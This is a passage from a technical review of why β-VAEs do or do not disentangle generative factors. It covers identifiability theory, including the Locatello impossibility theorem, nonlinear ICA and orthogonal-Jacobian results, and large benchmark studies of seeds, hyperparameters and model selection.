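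Reizinger and colleagues describe when the two do match. They study a VAE whose decoder noise shrinks towards zero. In that limit they prove that the encoder inverts the decoder, and that the ELBO approaches the log-likelihood minus

$$\sum_j\ln\|c_j\|-\ln|\det J|.$$

This is the gap in Hadamard's inequality. In the example with lengths 4 and 1, it is zero for the aligned code and 0.75 nats for the mixed one. Gresele and several of the same co-authors had proposed this penalty in 2021 as independent mechanism analysis. Their idea was that separate causes should influence the data in separate ways, which they expressed as orthogonal columns. If the process that made the images has orthogonal columns, the ELBO's looseness pulls the model towards that process.

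Their proof needs as many latents as pixels, an encoder of unlimited capacity and almost no decoder noise. For β-VAE, the limit requires β times the noise variance to go to zero, which is the opposite of how people use the method. Experiments support the prediction under less extreme conditions. When they broke the orthogonality of an artificial dataset, the match between learned and true factors got worse. They also trained an ordinary VAE on rendered sprites, and its four latents had correlations of 0.996 with horizontal position, 0.989 with vertical position, 0.989 with colour and 0.933 with size. They left out shape and rotation, which were known to cause problems, and replaced the normal prior with a Beta distribution that matched the true factors. That prior is not rotationally symmetric, so it could have determined the axes without the posterior.

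Allen replaces the approximations with an exact identity. For a Gaussian decoder with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best posterior covariance for an image satisfies

$$\Sigma^{-1}=I+\frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_{q(z|x)}\big[J^\top J-(x-\hat x)^\top H\big],$$

where $\hat x$ is the decoder's output and $H$ holds its second derivatives, that is, its curvature. Allen then defines disentanglement statistically, as a distribution over images that splits into independent one-dimensional pieces with one latent each. He proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold. The Jacobian's columns must be orthogonal, and the length of column $j$ must not depend on any latent except $j$.

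The identity also suggests why disentangling is unreliable. A diagonal posterior only forces an average over the codes the encoder draws for an image to be diagonal. Within that average, the slope and curvature terms can cancel, and errors at one code can offset errors at another. A larger β widens the posteriors, so the pressure to be diagonal covers more of the code space and neighbouring images share it. Allen trained VAEs with ten latents on dSprites, with five runs per setting. The MIG and the diagonality of both terms broadly increased with β when the posteriors were diagonal, but there was no clear trend with full covariances. Lowering β from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp pictures and good disentanglement, much as DynamicVAE did.

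The true factors of dSprites break Allen's second condition, because the column for position is longer when the object is large. Moving a 10×10 square by one pixel changes 20 pixels, but moving a 5×5 square changes only 10. A model that recovered the true factors perfectly would therefore not count as disentangled in Allen's sense.

### Altering the images

If alignment depends on how factors change pixels, then a small change to the pixels should destroy it even if the factors stay the same. To test this, Zietlow and colleagues trained several β-VAEs on a dataset and kept the most and least disentangled, as measured by MIG. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, based on its factor values, that made the image easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. On a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel could change by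 at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3D Shapes. As a control, they added random noise of the same size.

They then trained new models on each version, using ten seeds each and as many latents as factors. SlowVAE is a VAE that uses the order of images in time. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also uses this order but is not a VAE.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Noise |
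|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On 3D Shapes, the designed pattern lowers the β-VAE's MIG from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a plain autoencoder, while random noise does no harm. PCL keeps its score, so the factors can still be recovered from the data. The dSprites result is weaker, because noise alone lowers the β-VAE's score to 0.14 and hurts FactorVAE more than the designed pattern does. Zietlow and colleagues think noise hides the factors that change few pixels, such as orientation.

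Retuning did not restore the VAEs' disentanglement. On the altered 3D Shapes, scores recovered somewhat at much stronger regularisation, but only once fewer latents were active than there were factors. The FactorVAE and β-TCVAE rows show that penalising total correlation does not prevent the drop in scores, so much of these methods' success also depends on the same property of the images.

The patterns come from a network trained to make VAEs fail, and ordinary images do not contain patterns made this way. The experiment shows that the factors alone do not determine what a β-VAE learns, but it does not measure how often the latents line up badly with the factors on ordinary images.

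Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, used the reconstruction loss to measure the distance between images in the standard datasets, treating one image as the decoder's reconstruction of the other. Along most factors, this distance grows with the difference in factor value. For example, an 8×8 square shifted by one pixel differs from the original in 16 pixels, and one shifted by four pixels differs in 64. In a trained β-VAE, the distances between codes followed the distances between images. A VAE can thus put positions in the right order because nearby positions overlap. Models score worse on Cars3D, where the distances follow the factors less closely.

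Michlo and colleagues then built a dataset without this overlap. They illustrate the idea with a chess piece that can stand only in the middle of a square. Any two positions differ by the same number of pixels, so the loss does not reflect that one square lies between two others. On their dataset, VAE-based methods failed to disentangle factors that are obvious to a person. A different reconstruction loss, designed so that distances between images again followed the factors, restored disentanglement on the same images. This also helps explain why the 2017 group saw scores fall as the steps between factor values widened.

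One explanation is that VAEs disentangle by accident, because differences in the benchmark factors match pixel distances between images. This explains how the codes are arranged better than why each latent lines up with a single factor, since rotating the codes preserves every distance between them, as proponents of the explanation acknowledge. The diagonal posterior is still needed to determine the rotation.

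### Causes or directions of pixel change

To separate the two possibilities, suppose two lamps light a face, and their brightnesses vary independently, each with a normal distribution. Each lamp adds its own pattern of light to the image, which can be treated as a vector of length 1. The patterns overlap because both lamps light the nose and forehead, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6.

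A code with one latent per lamp has columns of squared length 1 and 1, so the product is 1. Another code uses the sum and the difference of the two brightnesses, each divided by $\sqrt2$. These latents are also independent standard normals, so the prior fits them equally well. Their columns are orthogonal, with squared lengths 1.6 and 0.4, so the product is 0.64. With both latents active, the second code's loss is lower by $\beta\cdot\tfrac12\ln(1/0.64)\approx0.22\,\beta$ nats, a gap that grows with β. A β-VAE should therefore learn overall brightness and left-right contrast, even though the two lamps are the causes.

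In the benchmarks, many factors happen to change the image in nearly orthogonal ways. Moving a square to the right brightens pixels along its right edge and darkens them along its left edge, while enlarging it brightens both. If the two changes are multiplied pixel by pixel, the products sum to about zero. Scale and position also differ in how many pixels they affect, which determines how the latent axes are oriented. The evidence therefore favours the view that the latents follow directions of pixel change. β-VAE finds orthogonal directions, keeps those that change the image most, and separates them reliably only if their effects differ in size. These directions match the generative factors when the factors themselves have large, orthogonal effects of different sizes.

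The choice of reconstruction loss can change what a latent stands for. Squaring the decoder's errors, weighting them by colour channel or comparing images through a pretrained network each gives the columns of the decoder's Jacobian different lengths and angles. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that the latents recover the factors that generated the images, because those factors, such as the lamps in a scene, are the same under every loss.

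## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

In the two-lamp example, the β-VAE's objective favours directions of pixel change over causes. A more basic limit applies to every method trained on images alone. Different sets of independent factors can produce exactly the same images in the same proportions, so no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which set is the real one. Locatello and colleagues proved this in general form.

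### Mixing the factors without changing the data

Take two or more independent factors $z$ with density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. By the theorem, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ exist for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although almost everywhere each output of $f$ depends on every factor:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq0\quad\text{for all }i\text{ and }j.$$

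A renderer $g$ turns factors into images, $x=g(z)$. We can define new factors $\hat z=f(z)$ and a new renderer $\hat g$ that undoes the mixing and then applies $g$, so $\hat g(\hat z)$ is the same image as $g(z)$. The new factors are independent and have the same distribution as the old ones, so the old and new models give every image the same probability. But changing one new factor changes all the old ones.

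For two standard normal factors, the 45-degree rotation from the first section is such a function. Uniform factors need an extra step, because the values they can take fill a square, and a plain rotation would push its corners out of range. Let $a$ and $b$ be the horizontal and vertical position of a white square, each uniform between 0 and 1. Convert both to standard normal variables with $\Phi^{-1}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which leaves them independent, and convert back with $\Phi$:

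$$\hat a=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)+\Phi^{-1}(b)}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \hat b=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)-\Phi^{-1}(b)}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

A square at $a=0.9$, $b=0.5$ has normal values 1.28 and 0. Rotating them gives 0.91 and 0.91, so $\hat a=\hat b=0.82$. If the square moves straight up to $b=0.9$, $\hat a$ becomes 0.97 and $\hat b$ becomes 0.50. The vertical movement changes both new factors, yet over the whole dataset $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are independent and uniform, just as $a$ and $b$ are.

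The general proof follows the same steps, using each factor's cumulative distribution to convert it to a normal variable and then applying any rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. Infinitely many such matrices exist, so there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

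### The older result on nonlinear mixtures

The problem is older than deep learning and also affects independent component analysis (ICA). *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) reviews when ICA can recover independent sources from observed mixtures of them. If the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources, up to order, sign and scale, by finding a matrix that turns the mixtures into independent outputs. This works because outputs that still mix the sources are not independent.

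Nonlinear mixing removes this handle. For two observed variables, one can always compute

$$z_1=F(x_1),\qquad z_2=F(x_2\,|\,x_1),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution, conditional on $x_1$ in the second case. Whatever value $x_1$ takes, $z_2$ is uniform, so the two are independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published this argument in 1999, and Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the construction to work by Darmois in the 1950s.

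Suppose two sensors record the sum $a+b$ and the difference $a-b$ of two independent uniform sources. Whenever the sum is at most 1, the construction returns

$$z_1=\frac{(a+b)^2}{2},\qquad z_2=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

So the total and the first source's share of it are independent, just as $a$ and $b$ are. The first output always depends only on the first sensor. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as an independent component, which is absurd. In images, for example, the brightness of the top-left pixel could count as a factor.

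Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the 1999 result and extend it. They construct an alternative set of factors in which each new factor depends on every original one, so the ambiguity is as bad as it can be under the usual definition of disentanglement.

### What the theorem refutes

One program can draw white squares from $a$ and $b$, and another can draw them from $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ with the renderer $\hat g$. The two image collections are identical, so a β-VAE trained with the same seed learns the same code from both. If its latents match $a$ and $b$, they are entangled with $\hat a$ and $\hat b$, so the code does not recover the second program's factors.

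Therefore, no method can guarantee that it will recover independent factors from unlabelled images without assumptions about how the images were generated. More images do not help, and neither does a penalty on total correlation, which is zero for both sets of factors.

The theorem does not settle whether a β-VAE succeeds on a given dataset. The β-VAE's diagonal posterior makes its objective favour some decoders over others that give the images the same probability. Locatello and colleagues call for inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model must favour particular solutions, and the data must be such that the favoured solution is the true one. β-VAE already had the first kind of bias in 2017, although nobody had stated it.

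The theorem does not contradict the 2017 paper, which offers a hypothesis about recovery but no proof. It weakens the paper's argument from a factorised prior, though, because that prior fits $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ exactly as well as $a$ and $b$.

Probably nobody would ever write the second program, but that judgement relies on something other than the distribution of the images, such as a belief that real renderers are simple. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* acknowledges that real generative processes may have structure the theorem ignores. The useful question is then which structure is enough to recover the latent factors.

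### Observing something besides the images

Suppose each image comes with a side variable $u$, such as a class label or the segment of a video it belongs to. The factors are independent for each value of $u$, but their distributions change with $u$. For example, two normal factors might both have variance 1 in one segment but variances 4 and 1 in another. Rotating them by 45 degrees keeps them independent in the first segment but gives them a covariance of $(4-1)/2=1.5$ in the second. Only the unrotated factors are independent in both segments.

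Each further segment adds more such constraints. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe several proofs that the constraints determine the factors, even when the mixing is nonlinear, if the distributions vary enough. One method, time-contrastive learning, trains a network to predict which segment a data point came from. To do this well, the network must track how the distributions of the factors shift.

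In 2020 Khemakhem and colleagues brought this idea to VAEs by letting the prior depend on $u$. They also concluded that a model is unidentifiable if its prior does not depend on anything observed, whatever form the prior takes. β-VAE is such a model because it uses the same standard normal prior for every image.

Hyvärinen and colleagues doubt that VAEs without side information are suited to disentangling. They suggest treating a VAE as a nonlinear version of principal component analysis, in which the surface that the latents describe has meaning but the individual latents may not. In their illustration with four mixed signals, PCL recovers the sources and a VAE does not. PCL uses the order of the data in time, which may also explain why it kept its score on the altered 3D Shapes images.

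Labels can also determine what unlabelled data cannot, and few may be needed. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for about 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven datasets. On dSprites, that would be between 74 and about 3,700 images.

### Rendering that preserves distances

*When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) shows that the factors can be recovered without a side variable if they are independent and not Gaussian, and if the renderer is locally isometric. Local isometry means that a small step of size ε in the factors, in any direction, moves the image by ε. Equivalently, the renderer's Jacobian $J$ satisfies $J^\top J=I$.

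The procedure combines two classical algorithms, Hessian eigenmaps and ICA. Hessian eigenmaps runs a principal component analysis on the nearest neighbours of each image and joins the local results into one set of coordinates. With unlimited data, these coordinates are a linear mixture of the factors, which ICA then separates. The proof also holds when the mapping from factors to images is an isometry only after each factor is rescaled separately, for example when a square's position is recorded on a logarithmic scale.

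A white square of fixed size moving over a black background satisfies the assumption. To test less artificial cases, Horan and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic photographs, to make eight sets of 3,000 images. Each set varied along two known directions, such as the colour and pose of a cat. Their procedure recovered both directions on all eight sets. On one of the cat sets, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder designed to use few dimensions. The β-VAE's latents collapsed to the prior on that set, but this is a weak test of β-VAE because the value of β came from an earlier paper and the comparison was not meant to be exhaustive. The test also favours the procedure, because 3,000 images cover a two-dimensional surface densely.

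β-VAE is poorly placed to exploit this assumption even where the data satisfy it. If every direction moves the image equally, the factors are tied and the encoder's noise favours no set of axes. ICA breaks the tie by looking for outputs that are far from normal. β-VAE's prior pulls the latents towards a normal distribution, which removes some of the evidence ICA relies on.

### Recovering only coarse values

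Weaker assumptions can suffice if the goal is only to recover a discretised version of each factor, such as "small" or "large" in place of an exact size. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 theorem about this kind of recovery. Under the theorem, the factors may be correlated, but their joint density must jump at certain values of each factor, whatever the values of the others.

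Suppose the density of objects abruptly triples as size passes 0.5, at every position. A smooth, invertible renderer can bend the line "size = 0.5" into a curve, but it cannot remove the jump in density. A model that straightens all such curves into a grid therefore recovers the grid cell each image lies in. The mixing from the impossibility theorem does not prevent this. A density with a jump has a cumulative distribution with a kink, so the mixing function has kinks too, and a smooth decoder cannot compensate for them.

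β-VAE does not use this information. Its prior has no jumps, and no term in its objective looks for them. Barin Pacela and colleagues list it as having no identifiability guarantee. Their own method, Cliff, adds a penalty that rewards steep steps in the distribution of each latent and keeps the location of the steps the same whatever the other latents are. They report that it outperformed the other methods on every disentanglement benchmark they tried.

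### Factors with orthogonal effects

β-VAE comes closest to meeting an assumption about angles. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require the columns of the renderer's Jacobian to be orthogonal and let their lengths differ. An earlier paper, *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, had proved identifiability for conformal maps, the special case in which the columns at each point also have equal lengths.

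Simon and colleagues prove that independent factors are then identifiable up to their order and a rescaling of each, provided that at most one is Gaussian and two technical conditions hold. First, if the directions of two factors' effects change when the factors vary together, that change must also be detectable when each varies alone. Second, after every factor is rescaled to be uniform, the renderer must stay smooth up to the ends of each range. The second condition excludes the classic counterexample of rotated Gaussians, in which normal factors pass through a linear renderer, because a normal variable rescaled in this way changes infinitely fast at the ends.

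If the factors are dependent, the proof needs every combination of their values to be possible, however rare. The paper's example is altitude and temperature, which meet this condition because a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm.

The orthogonality assumption rules out the second world of white squares because the columns of the Jacobian of its renderer $\hat g$ are not always orthogonal. If $a$ and $b$ change the image in orthogonal directions and at equal rates, the angle between those columns is roughly 130 degrees for a square at $a=0.9$, $b=0.5$.

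Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns arbitrary renderers, although they present it as a challenge to that theorem. They change the meaning of "factor" by making orthogonal influence part of the definition of a meaningful concept. By that definition, two lamps whose light overlaps on a face are not separate concepts, even if someone can switch them on one at a time. Their result therefore does not guarantee recovery of the physical causes.

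β-VAE meets the assumption in part, since its diagonal posterior pushes the decoder's columns towards right angles. To see how much this matters, Simon and colleagues gave a β-VAE a flexible posterior and kept everything else the same. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3D Shapes and from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites. They also trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks with an exact likelihood, on artificial data that satisfied their assumptions. Flows without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data well and consistently missed the factors, while those with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly.

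### A plain autoencoder followed by ICA

If the right assumptions about the renderer are enough to recover the latent factors, the KL term may be unnecessary. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) tests this by running linear ICA on the latents of a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term.

The word "identifiable" is often used for two different properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining the model gives the same representation, up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the factors behind the data. A model can therefore learn the same representation every time it is retrained without recovering those factors.

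Their theory requires the decoder to be only approximately isometric. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, two trained models with the same outputs have the same latents up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. The bound loosens quickly, since the square root is already 0.46 at $L=0.1$. ICA then removes the rotation. To get from consistent latents to the true factors, they assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the true renderer also roughly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

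A check on MNIST compared pairs of autoencoders whose decoders preserved distances to varying degrees. The closer the decoders came to preserving distances, the better the two models in a pair agreed. Loosening the constraint improved reconstruction, so this approach also involves a trade-off with reconstruction quality.

For the comparison with β-VAE, they varied only the weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights that also limits how much the decoder stretches distances. There were twice as many latents as factors. The three measures (higher is better) are modularity (each latent encodes one factor), explicitness (the code captures all the information about a factor) and compactness (each factor sits in one latent). Modularity is closest to the 2017 definition of disentanglement. Each cell lists the three scores in that order.

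| Model | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 / 0.99 / 0.16 | 0.42 / 0.40 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.80 / 0.34 | 0.39 / 0.76 / 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 / 0.99 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.80 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.81 / 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 / 0.82 / 0.62 | 0.51 / 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.70 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.72 / 0.59 |
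| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.79 / 0.99 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.71 / 0.83 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.82 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.83 / 0.40 |

The autoencoder with ICA scores clearly higher than β-VAE on modularity for 3D Shapes and slightly higher for Isaac3D. The two tie on Falcor3D, and β-VAE leads by 0.01 on MPI3D. β-VAE has better compactness on three of the four datasets and on average.

Nelson and colleagues did not train the β-VAE or the β-TCVAE. They took the results for both from a 2023 benchmark by Hsu and colleagues, which averaged five seeds, while their own results average three. Following that benchmark, they used the true factors to choose the best settings, so the figures show what each method can reach when labels are available for tuning. Their appendix gives a standard error of 0.17 for the modularity on Isaac3D, much larger than the lead of 0.04 there. It also lists some different values,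 such as an explicitness of 0.66 instead of 0.40 for the plain autoencoder on MPI3D. The claim of state-of-the-art results is too strong, because the same appendix includes an autoencoder with discrete latents, also from the 2023 benchmark, that has higher modularity on all four datasets.

Applying linear ICA to the plain autoencoder's code gives a large gain on three datasets. Linear ICA can only rotate and rescale a code, so on those datasets the code was already close to a linear mixture of the factors, even though training did not push it towards a factorised prior. On the camera images of MPI3D, ICA raised modularity by only 0.02.

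The assumptions are hard to check outside such benchmarks, and Nelson and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their one test on data without known factors used a large autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. They trained classifiers to tell genetically altered cells from untreated ones and tested them on unseen batches of images. For all six genes, rotating the standardised code with ICA raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.004 to 0.025 compared with leaving it unrotated. A random rotation lowered it for five genes and changed it by 0.001 for the sixth. The ICA axes therefore carry some meaning for cell images, but it is not known whether they are the factors that produced the images.

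## What thousands of trained models showed

The impossibility theorem does not determine how often β-VAE succeeds on the datasets researchers use. Locatello and colleagues tested this in the same paper by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. A year later, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) added an eighth dataset, the camera images of MPI3D, which brought the total to more than 14,000 models.

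"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (2019) compared six methods, each at six strengths of its main penalty, with 50 random seeds per combination. That makes 1,800 models per dataset, or 12,600 on seven datasets and 14,400 on eight. The settings were chosen in advance, partly from the ranges in earlier papers, and were not adjusted after the results were seen.

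| Method | Setting | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| Capacity-controlled β-VAE | final capacity $C$ (nats) | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | γ | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE, both versions | weight on covariances | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

All models used the same convolutional network with ten latents, a Bernoulli decoder, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. The datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (renderings of car models), SmallNORB (photographs of toys) and three harder versions of dSprites: one with randomly coloured shapes, one with noise in the background, and one with patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* in the background.

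Using the same network for every method keeps differences in architecture out of the comparison, but it also means some methods were tested under conditions they weren't designed for. For instance, β-TCVAE was trained with batches of 64 images instead of the original 2,048. The grid also has no β below 1, where Fil and colleagues got their best MPI3D scores. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used mostly synthetic images with a few independent, uniformly distributed factors, and they did not vary the number of latents.

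### Method, setting and seed

On every dataset, the scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently ahead. Scores also varied widely between seeds. On Cars3D, a poor setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one.

In their 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues used linear regression to predict each disentanglement score, first from the method alone, then from the method and its setting. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance, and the method and setting together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. Retraining one model with new seeds therefore typically spreads its scores about two-thirds as widely (√0.41 ≈ 0.64) as varying the method, setting and seed together.

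The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table gives the shares from the journal version for two scores.

| Dataset | 2017 score: method | 2017 score: method and setting | MIG: method | MIG: method and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 31% | 64% | 27% | 71% |
| dSprites, random colours | 30% | 68% | 25% | 75% |
| dSprites, noisy background | 17% | 27% | 10% | 29% |
| dSprites, *The Scream* | 90% | 93% | 45% | 66% |
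| 3D Shapes | 33% | 61% | 21% | 57% |
| Cars3D | 1% | 5% | 34% | 60% |
| SmallNORB | 68% | 87% | 72% | 89% |
| MPI3D, camera images | 61% | 91% | 45% | 56% |

On Cars3D, the seed accounts for 95% of the variance in the 2017 score, probably in part because the dataset has only three factors. A code that cleanly represents two of them scores 100%, so the method and setting may make little difference. On the *Scream* images, the method accounts for 90% of the variance, at least partly because the capacity-controlled β-VAE did badly there.

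The journal version repeats the 2019 averages of 37% and 59%, but the shares in its own table average 43% and 64%. Most of the increase comes from the interventional robustness score, which the 2019 study did not include and which depends far more on the method than the other scores do.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and hyperparameters matter more than the choice of method. The figures support this only for the two combined, since the method explains 37% and the hyperparameter setting adds only 22 percentage points. The setting's share would also rise or fall with the width of the grid.

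Newer comparisons use far fewer runs, which is a problem because results vary so much with the random seed. The 2026 test of a plain autoencoder with ICA averaged three seeds per model. The standard error of a three-run average is 58% of the standard deviation between seeds, so a small lead over β-VAE on such a test can easily be due to chance.

How disentangled a model appears also depends on the score used. Locatello and colleagues show traversals of two models trained on 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled, but the first has a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the second has 0.33 and 0.94. The rankings differ because MIG penalises a factor spread over several latents, while DCI disentanglement penalises a latent that holds several factors. Across the whole study, most scores agreed well on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mildly on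 the other datasets.

### Independent samples, dependent means

A larger β should make the latents more independent over the dataset. To check this, Locatello and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the codes of 10,000 images from each dataset and computed its total correlation. They did this once with codes sampled from the posteriors and once with the posterior means, which people use as the representation after training.

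For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a larger β lowered the total correlation of the sampled codes on every dataset but substantially raised the total correlation of the means. The version of DIP-VAE that penalises covariances between the means was the exception, and the total correlation of its means was low throughout.

The encoder's noise can explain the difference between the sampled latents and their means, because it adds to each latent's variance but not to the covariance between latents. Take two weakly used latents, each with a total variance of 1, of which 0.05 comes from the means and 0.95 from the noise. If the means have a covariance of 0.04, they have a correlation of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and a total correlation of 0.51 nats, while the sampled latents have a correlation of 0.04 and a total correlation of about 0.001 nats. A larger β widens the posteriors, which increases the share of noise, so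 the total correlation in the objective reflects less of the dependence between the means.

Every disentanglement score in the study uses the means, as the 2017 score does. A penalty on the sampled codes can therefore make their dimensions more independent without making those of the means any more independent.

### Choosing a model without labels

Someone with unlabelled images has to pick one model from many runs. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities that need no labels could guide the choice: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the sampled codes. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some datasets, but no pattern held across all of them. They concluded that selecting models this way is unlikely to work.

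They also tested whether a setting chosen on one labelled dataset would work on another. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked the best setting by one score on one dataset, then compared it with a randomly chosen model at a new seed. Ties counted as wins, so a useless rule would win slightly more than half the trials.

| How the setting was chosen | Wins against a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 81.9% |
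| Same dataset, different score | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different score | 52.7% |

Even with labels for the same dataset and the same score, the chosen setting loses almost one trial in five, because the new seed can be bad. Good settings carried over reliably only between dSprites and its coloured version. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* is slightly more positive, concluding that transferring settings may help, but it also concludes that transfer cannot separate good runs from bad ones.

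Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed using the variation between seeds to select models. They started from Rolínek and colleagues' result that a VAE favours particular axes. Runs that find these axes should learn similar latents, up to order and sign, while entangled runs should each be entangled differently.

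Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), compares each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds. For a pair of models, let $R_{ab}$ be the strength of the relation between latent $a$ of one and latent $b$ of the other, for example the absolute value of their correlation over the dataset. With $d$ and $d'$ informative latents in the two models, the score of the pair is

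$$\frac{1}{d+d'}\left[\sum_b\frac{\max_a R_{ab}^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}}+\sum_a\frac{\max_b R_{ab}^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right],$$

where the outer sums skip latents that have collapsed to the prior. The model's final score is the median over its pairs. If two models each have two latents and these match one to one, the score is 1. If one model's latents are a 45-degree mixture of the other's, every $R_{ab}$ is about 0.71 and the score falls to 0.35.

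Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models trained on dSprites, 3D Shapes and Cars3D. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four label-based scores, or 0.60 when they compared models across all settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. For β-VAE on dSprites, five comparisons per model gave a correlation of 0.51 with the 2017 score, and 45 gave 0.61.

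UDR therefore predicts a label-based score almost as well as another label-based score does. Its main weakness is that it does not penalise missing factors. Duan and colleagues note that models with fewer factors often score higher, since current methods tend to separate factors more cleanly when they encode fewer. UDR also cannot recognise a single good model among bad ones, because no other model learns matching factors.

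Runs can also agree without recovering the true factors. In the example of the two lamps, a β-VAE should learn overall brightness and left-right contrast with every seed, so UDR would give it a high score even though neither latent stands for a lamp. Duan and colleagues accept this. They note that colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and they count either code as disentangled. Their method can find runs that learned the axes a VAE tends to learn, but whether those are the axes a user wants depends on the images.

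### How far a hundred labels go

Labels remove that ambiguity by identifying which factors the user means. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues trained more than 52,000 models to find out how many labels are necessary. They used 100 or 1,000 labelled images from each of dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and 3D Shapes.

Labels were first used to choose among models trained without them. Rankings by MIG and by DCI disentanglement on only 100 labelled images generally agreed well with rankings on 10,000 test images. The 2017 and FactorVAE scores cannot be used this way with a fixed collection of photographs, because they require producing new images in which one factor stays fixed.

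The labels were also used in training, where an extra loss pushed the first few latent means towards the known factor values. The rest of the objective still used all the unlabelled images. With 100 labels, this method beat choosing among unsupervised models in 70.5% of trials, each on a random score and dataset. An encoder trained on the labels alone did worse than both, so the unlabelled images helped.

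The labels did not have to be precise. Training with them still won 64.8% of trials when the labels were rounded to at most five values, and 67.5% when each label had a 10% chance of being random. When annotators labelled only two of the factors, the two uses of 100 labels worked equally well. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors accurately.

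### Correlated factors

Factors are often correlated in ordinary data, unlike in the benchmark datasets. For example, taller people tend to have longer feet. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see how the methods perform on such data.

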